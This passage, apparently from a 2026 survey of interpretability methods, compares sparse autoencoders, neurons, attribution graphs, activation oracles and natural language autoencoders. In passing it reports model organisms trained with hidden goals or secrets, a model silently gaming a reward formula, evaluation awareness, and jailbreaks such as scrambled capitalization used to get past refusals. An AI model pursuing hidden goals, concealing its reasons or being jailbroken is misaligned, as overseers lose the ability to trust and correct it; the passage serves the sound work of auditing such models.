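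Some commenters doubted that this was a fair test. Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a sparse probe generalise, because a classifier does not necessarily work best when it depends on only a few concepts. Another commenter noted that a model might represent harm slightly differently from how the benchmark defines it. A faithful SAE would then capture the model's representation and perform worse than a probe fitted to the benchmark. The DeepMind team replied that its decision also rested on failures in several other applications, and that the successes were mostly in niche or contrived tasks.

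Marks preferred tests in which a person reads the features and decides which ones a classifier may use. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had removed gender from a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies. They did this without any data labelled for gender, which an ordinary probe can't do. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks conceded that this made the result less impressive.

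DeepMind's result is good evidence that linear probes detect properties better than SAEs do when researchers can label those properties. The remaining argument for SAEs is that they can reveal properties nobody thought to label.

### How researchers use SAEs in 2026

The DeepMind team had one success of this kind during the same project. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before training the final classifiers, so using the SAE improved the data for the linear probes as well. Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar faults, so an SAE may not have been necessary.

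Anthropic uses SAEs mainly to investigate behaviour. According to its June 2026 description, researchers usually find transcripts in which a model does something concerning, look for important features active in them, and then use those features as probes on other transcripts or in attribution graphs. Some of these features respond to signs of distress or to evaluation awareness. Researchers have also given SAEs to auditors searching for hidden goals.

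The volume of output is a practical problem. An SAE produces a separate list of features for every token, so even a short transcript can yield thousands of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or the choice of a particular word. Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program tried averaging the model's activations over a whole turn of conversation and training an SAE on the averages. Using Qwen2.5-7B, they compared this SAE with an ordinary one on a conversation in which an assistant says the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the SAE trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

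A language model judge chose the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But using only the features, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones. Averaging makes the general character of a reply easier to see but loses some detail.

### Goodfire's case for neurons

Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, argues that the field didn't need SAEs to separate the concepts in networks because they were never mixed together. His essay reinterprets early evidence for superposition that he helped produce. For instance, he says the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both have in common.

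Cammarata's main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that each neuron would combine more unrelated concepts.

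He explains most of the remaining oddities by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new functions from old ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these functions were unrelated.

Neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". From preliminary audits, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

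These figures depend on how weak an activation still counts and on what the person or tool judging the texts considers a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. One auditing tool found unrelated jobs for this neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata regards the percentages as a rough guide. A sufficiently imaginative observer can connect almost any two uses of a neuron after the fact, so a better test is whether a description predicts what the neuron will do next.

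In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests at Goodfire on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The feed-forward components of this mixture-of-experts model consist of many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easier than distinguishing them from passages that nearly activate it.

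In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture what neurons do when they are strongly active.

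In the paper's best-known result, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts for each token and layer, and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, for example, the typical probability given to the correct token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. This suggests that a small share of the neurons has most of the influence at any moment, although an average can hide serious damage to a few rare tokens.

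### What the replies dispute

Some of the support comes from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), based on work in Anthropic's Fellows Program, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate it are unrelated, but its effect on the output is the same. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

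The pruning result looks less impressive across more models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models (those without separate experts).

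Goodfire had also left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included this expert in the count, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. These corrections change the estimate of how many neurons matter, but whether each one is legible remains open. The group plans to test Cammarata's 90% estimate separately.

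Legibility may also depend on the texts that researchers examine. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations matter most in new situations, where a model is likely to surprise its developers. The post suggests testing descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron's description could be accurate for ordinary text and fail on these inputs. The post also proposes that an explanation should let researchers predict the model's behaviour better than they could by reading the prompt.

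Researchers at other institutions doubted that the findings change much, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the best models' internal computation. Cammarata himself said that the findings were not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

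Complex behaviour is hard to explain mainly because it depends on combinations of neurons. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, explaining a single token from the largest Gemma 3 model would mean considering 286,000 labels, and a reply can run to thousands of tokens. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get even one fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

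Neurons have a practical advantage because researchers can study them without training a second network or losing information in a reconstruction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE features did in DeepMind's comparison. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

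Whichever unit researchers choose, they still have to work out how the units interact to produce an answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they could do this without an SAE, by tracing a model's computation directly through its neurons. The resulting set of neurons was as sparse as the set of features they got with an SAE.

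## Attribution graphs: tracing the steps of a computation

A circuit is a set of parts in a network that together produce some behaviour, along with the connections through which they influence one another. Researchers draw it as a graph, with neurons or features as the nodes and an edge wherever one node affects another. With labelled features, an investigator can see that a model represented both Dallas and Texas while answering a question. The circuit can also show whether the Dallas feature activated the Texas feature, and whether the answer depended on the Texas feature.

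An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps in a model's computation of one output token on one prompt. Anthropic developed the best-known method for building one.

### How to build an attribution graph

Feed-forward components are hard to trace because thousands of neurons transform the input at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces these components with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that uses features in place of neurons. An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts a feed-forward component's output from its input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one. Training again balances accuracy against sparsity. Of the 30 million features Anthropic trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 are active on an average token.

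The substitute makes mistakes, so the researchers add error nodes that supply the difference between its output and the original's. If the original component outputs (2.0, 1.0) and the features add up to (1.7, 1.1), the error node contributes (0.3, −0.1). With these corrections, the substitute exactly matches the original's output on this prompt. But nobody can interpret an error node or trace what caused it.

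Attention causes a different problem, because the amount that each position takes from earlier positions depends on the activations themselves. The researchers record these amounts on the prompt and hold them fixed, and they do the same for a step that rescales the activations. Everything between two features is then addition and multiplication by constants. The effect of an earlier feature on a later one is

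*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is the strength of the earlier feature. To find *w*, the researchers follow that feature's output through the fixed attention and the residual stream and measure how far it points along the direction that the later feature reads.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, which promotes the word "Austin". The "Texas" feature contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and an error node contributes 0.3, the "say Austin" feature receives 3.0 in total, half of it from "Texas".

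Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It converts each edge into a share of what its target receives and multiplies the shares along every path to the output. If "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to "say Austin", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" accounts for 30% of the input to "say Austin". The algorithm adds up the paths from each node to measure its influence on the output, then removes nodes with little influence. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the share of behaviour the graph explains by 20%.

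A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, so researchers group those that play the same role on the prompt into "supernodes". For example, when a model was completing an acronym, the prompt activated three features for the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the letter D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped the three features into one supernode.

The graph describes the substitute, which might reach the same answer by different steps than the original model. Researchers therefore finish by suppressing or activating groups of features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph.

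### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which promoted "say Austin". Features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features, which also promoted "say Austin". A shortcut that bypassed the "Texas" step operated alongside these two paths.

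When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" features weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". If the shortcut had determined the answer by itself, replacing Texas with California should have made no difference.

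The results of interventions don't always match the graph this closely. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku estimated the rough size of the answer along one path and worked out its last digit along another. On the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a "6 + 9" feature, which promoted answers ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the correct tens digit. Suppressing the features for 9 should likewise have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph had identified features that affected the answer but had not fully captured how they combined.

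### How much the graphs explain, and at what cost

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as existence proofs and a biased sample, since they chose successes to publish. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One reason is that the substitute only partly reproduces the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues ran it without error nodes on an 18-layer research model, the best version favoured the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test left out tokens that the original predicted with high confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. For Haiku, they reported a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a representative graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could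 be traced back to the prompt through features, and the rest began at error nodes.

Errors are most common on unusual text, which is often what safety investigators care about. One prompt was a request for a program to search for passwords, written with scrambled capitalization to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

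Another gap is that the graphs don't explain attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model had copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it had recognised that option as correct, because that happened in the attention step. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns in terms of features. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model may make up an answer because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

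The interventions are a fairly lenient check, because researchers usually change several features at once and report the layer range with the largest effect. In a more systematic test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the substitute model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore less reliable for long chains of steps than for neighbouring steps.

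*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that an expert takes one to two hours to label and group a graph. Each graph explains one token, so annotating a 500-token reply would take 500 to 1,000 hours.

### Replications

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes free software, released in May 2025, that let outside researchers test the method on open models. Later that year, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode jointly reported that they had reproduced many of the original findings in smaller models. Their graphs generally made sense, though some parts were missing or uninterpretable. In many cases, however, the graphs had too many error nodes for the researchers to trace the important circuits.

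A replication is more informative if researchers already know part of the answer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests circuit tracing on how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A 2023 study had found neurons that together promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and used it to build an attribution graph for this sentence. The transcoder matched the model's next token 59% of the time.

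Many of the most influential features promoted later years. But the top feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even if the war had begun in 1790. Another feature contributed only for starting years between 06 and 14. The graph pointed to the right kind of computation, but its features divided up that computation differently from the neurons in the earlier study.

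### Why one graph doesn't give a rule

The joint report calls attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. The attention pattern, the error nodes and the set of active features are specific to one prompt, and any of them may change on the next.

The steps of a computation can change even when the output stays the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Someone who had studied only one prompt might have labelled a feature "say 'during'" and wrongly expected it to explain the other eleven.

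Addition is simple enough to check more thoroughly. The researchers plotted the activity of Haiku's features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they looked only at features involved in these sums, most of the connections made sense. They also found that they had mislabelled several features when working only from text examples. Few behaviours have inputs that anyone could list in full, and labels for something like refusal are harder to check than labels for digits.

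Even a complete set of graphs might miss the general method. The joint report notes other evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. The graphs instead show many separate features for particular combinations of digits. Transcoders learn to reproduce outputs, and their training does not require them to preserve the shape of the underlying representation.

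### Training models that are easier to trace

Another approach is to train a model to have simpler circuits from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by setting most of the weights in each table to zero after every training step, keeping only the largest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each neuron had only a few connections.

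They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which suggests the model depended on it.

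One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether the model closes a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the point where the model has to close the text.

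These circuits apply to a whole task, so researchers can use them to predict behaviour on new inputs. Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens, but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

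Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. The researchers also had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it unlikely that such models will ever reach frontier capabilities. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day, even though they had chosen circuits that looked simple.

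They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and transferred the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. They suggest building sparse counterparts for narrow but important behaviours such as deception, though nobody had yet shown that this would work. More recently, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reported that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

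### Tracing more prompts and larger models

Work in 2026 has mostly tried to reduce the resources that tracing requires. The neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, need no transcoder, so they have no error nodes. The method still treats attention and other nonlinear steps as fixed when it calculates influence, but the researchers test the resulting circuits in the original model.

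On a test of whether Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce its behaviour almost perfectly when the researchers set all other neurons to their average values, though other sets of neurons might pass the same test. For the Dallas question, the method found 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Haiku. Changing the strength of five of the groups changed the model's top answer, but changing the "state" group did not. For most of 50 questions about state capitals, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

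Choosing 23 neurons out of 257 by hand doesn't scale, so *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the labelling and grouping. The system records which input words each neuron depends on and which outputs it promotes, groups neurons with similar records, and has language models write and score descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that produced harmful medical advice, and the researchers could use them to steer the model. They repeated their analyses on Qwen3 32B, a model four times as large. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended tracing to a model that also takes in images, but human experts still had to work out the final circuits.

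Patel and colleagues used a much simpler system. They gave a language model the descriptions of the features in a graph and asked it to group them, which cost roughly $0.05 to $0.60 per graph. In graphs of the small model Gemma 2 2B answering 100 two-step questions like the Dallas one, the system found the intermediate state or country 97 times. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known mechanism.

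They then processed 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia and had another model select ten for people to read. Two were interesting. In one, the text said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were already active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". This may be a sign of planning, but testing that would require intervening on those features.

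## Translating activations into natural language

A person or another model has to label the parts of a feature or an attribution graph before anyone can read it. Some methods instead turn an activation directly into words. Their output is much easier to read, but readers may not notice when a fluent description is wrong.

### From an activation to a list of words

The logit lens is the simplest of these methods. It compares an activation from an earlier layer with the stored vectors for the vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer. Suppose the activation is (1, 2), the stored vector for "spider" is (1, 0) and the one for "web" is (0, 1). "Spider" scores 1 and "web" scores 2, so the lens lists "web" first.

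This works only if the earlier layer represents concepts along the same directions as the last one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) call this assumption reasonable in late layers but find that it breaks down in earlier ones. The tuned lens instead learns a separate translation for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tended to produce the answer rather than the intermediate step.

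Both lenses only rank single tokens. To get whole sentences, researchers can insert an activation into a prompt and have the model continue from there, but the result depends heavily on the prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes a test of this on the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using averaged activations from scientific documents. When the prompt was a question about the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt introduced a scientific abstract, the continuation contained some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. Ordinary language models aren't trained to read activations in place of words, so researchers began training models to do this.

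### Decoders that answer questions

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a decoder, a language model that takes in the activations of another model, the target, and answers questions about them. The main obstacle was a lack of labelled training data, so they gave the target an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and therefore knew at least one thing its activations should contain. Another language model wrote the instructions, along with questions and answers about them. The decoder learned to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations.

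Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to decoders meant to answer any question about an activation. They used about a million training examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions, as in LatentQA, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the decoder had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after those whose activations it received. These prediction examples need no labels, so researchers can make them from any text.

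The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target's activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder:

*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| · *v*/|*v*|

If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation *v* of (0, 20) is scaled down to that length, becoming (0, 5), and adding it to *h* gives (3, 9). This scaling lets one oracle read activations from layers whose activations typically have very different lengths.

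The most demanding tests used models that researchers had trained to keep a secret. One set of models played the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from such models, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that followed a hidden, encoded instruction, the scores were 59% and 52%. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each test and used whichever did better on separate validation prompts. For one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a black-box method that had the model complete a user's message beginning "The secret is".

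### Where the answers come from

An oracle's answer depends on the question as well as the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simple rewordings of the question raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about 10%. One rewording replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern. The oracles' answers also included made-up reasons. For a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one answer was that users choose the code "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable.

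Yes-or-no answers can hide information that an oracle has extracted from activations. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that oracles based on the Qwen models often answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle was right 50% of the time, which is chance level, but its AUROC was 0.83 because it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases, though not high enough to change the answer.

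A bigger concern is that an oracle may recover the nearby text from the activation and answer from that, a shortcut researchers call text inversion. More than half the training examples reward this skill. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested for this shortcut with mathematics problems, some of which lacked information needed for the solution. They looked for phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that fit solutions to both the complete and the incomplete version of a problem. The phrase was the same in both, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

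An oracle's answers may also come from what it learned as a language model. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle based on Qwen3 about topics that Qwen is trained to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Its answers contained more of the censored information when the researchers gave it no activations. Apparently the training that turned Qwen3 into an oracle had loosened the censorship, and the answers came from facts the model had already learned.

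However, oracles do extract some information that is not in the text. When Jakkli and colleagues steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, its writing was almost unchanged. A language model could not detect the shift from the text, but the oracle could. In another test, they asked the oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, or about 5% after they excluded cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text.

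Better training data helps. Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split chains of thought in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. This and other changes raised the score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They also recommend asking the oracle repeatedly. On a secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time, but this happened in only 19.4% of cases.

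Agreement between samples does not rule out a consistent error. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that fail on a particular concept and are usually confident when they do, so ten samples could easily give the same wrong answer. Whether decoders generalise beyond their training data was still unsettled in November 2026, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

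### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, have two parts. The activation verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from this description alone. If the reconstructor succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activation. NLAs need neither labelled activations nor a question.

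Both parts start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction. Training minimises

E|*h* − AR(*z*)|²

where *h* is the original activation scaled to length 1, *z* is the description, AR(*z*) is the reconstruction, and E means the average over many activations and descriptions.

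Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variance explained, which compares the NLA's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variance.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learned to write this summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Because the summaries were Opus 4.5's guesses about what goes on in a language model, the verbalizer's descriptions may inherit biases from them.

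After the warm start, the two parts train together. The reconstructor learns by regression, adjusting its weights so that its output moves closer to *h*. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with −|*h* − AR(*z*)|² as the reward, because its output consists of separate words, which can't be moved slightly in the right direction. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first and less likely to write ones like the last. A penalty helps keep the text readable.

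The finished NLAs explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs and raised this fraction from 0.38 to 0.71. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, since it writes about 500 tokens for each activation.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

The reconstructor also lets researchers edit a description and test whether the edit changes what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". Earlier work with attribution graphs had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme at the end of the first line. The NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activations at the line break also mentioned a rabbit many times, and included phrases that weren't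 in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket".

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

They then replaced the model's activation *h* at the line break with

*h* + α|*h*| · Δ/|Δ|

where α sets the strength of the change. For example, if the reconstructions are (0.6, 0.8) for the original and (0.8, 0.6) for the edited version, Δ is (0.2, −0.2). Scaled to length 1, it is (0.71, −0.71). If *h* is (6, 8), its length is 10, and with α = 0.5 the model continues from (9.5, 4.5). Adding the difference, and not the edited reconstruction itself, preserves information in *h* that the description left out.

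At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

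Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit may only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of the formula. Steering the model with the resulting direction produced odd answers much more often than steering with a random direction. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the model's tendency to give even answers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

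### How far to trust a description

Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the two parts could develop a private code. For example, the order of the passages could carry information that no human reader would notice. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences made them much worse, but it also removes ordinary information. A private code remains possible, because in some early runs without the warm start the text became garbled while reconstruction improved.

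The descriptions generally agreed well with SAE features active on the same tokens. This agreement provides only limited support for the descriptions, because features tend to be broader than the claims in them. For example, a feature for Korean history would fit a claim about any Korean king.

The NLA often made false claims about the text. For example, it wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a source called "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". In a check of many claims, a language model rated those about themes as true more often than those about names or quotations. The false claims were usually still related to the text.

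The training objective may explain part of this pattern. If an activation represents a Korean dynasty, naming the wrong king from it may still help the reconstructor more than naming no king. When the researchers deleted single claims, removing true ones harmed the reconstruction most, followed by relevant false ones and then irrelevant false ones. These differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so the researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them with other methods.

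The layer an NLA reads also affects what its descriptions contain. One model organism had a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the reward model, which scores answers during training. An NLA that read a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned such biases in general, while one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits that resulted from them. A description may therefore omit a goal because the researchers read the wrong layer.

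NLAs have still been useful for suggesting what to investigate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in tests on this model organism, an automated auditor without access to the training data found the hidden motivation 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. Anthropic also used NLAs in its pre-release assessments of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and to find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages.

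These uses depend on claims about what a model is thinking, which are much harder to check than claims about the text. Anyone can look up whether a passage mentions a certain king, but there is no similar record of what a model suspects. Even if 70% of the checkable claims turn out to be true, that rate may not hold for claims about the model's thoughts.

The real figure could be lower. The verbalizer might detect from an activation that the text describes a contrived scenario and add that the model finds it suspicious, because the warm start taught it what a model would plausibly think. The figure could also be higher, because a suspicion that affects everything the model writes is more like a theme than a detail. Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the suspicion is real, since a false claim of suspicion could still help the reconstructor by indicating what kind of text the activation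 came from.

More informative tests keep the text the same and change the model's internal state, as Jakkli and colleagues did with oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to this when they steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from recognising a test. As expected, the NLA's descriptions mentioned testing more often when the model was steered towards recognition and less often when it was steered away. This shows that the descriptions respond to the internal state, but it doesn't measure how often a particular claim about that state is correct.

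### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that returns to lists of single words but bases them on cause and effect. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to an activation would affect what the model says, both immediately and later in the text. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculate

*J* = E[∂*h*(final)/∂*h*]

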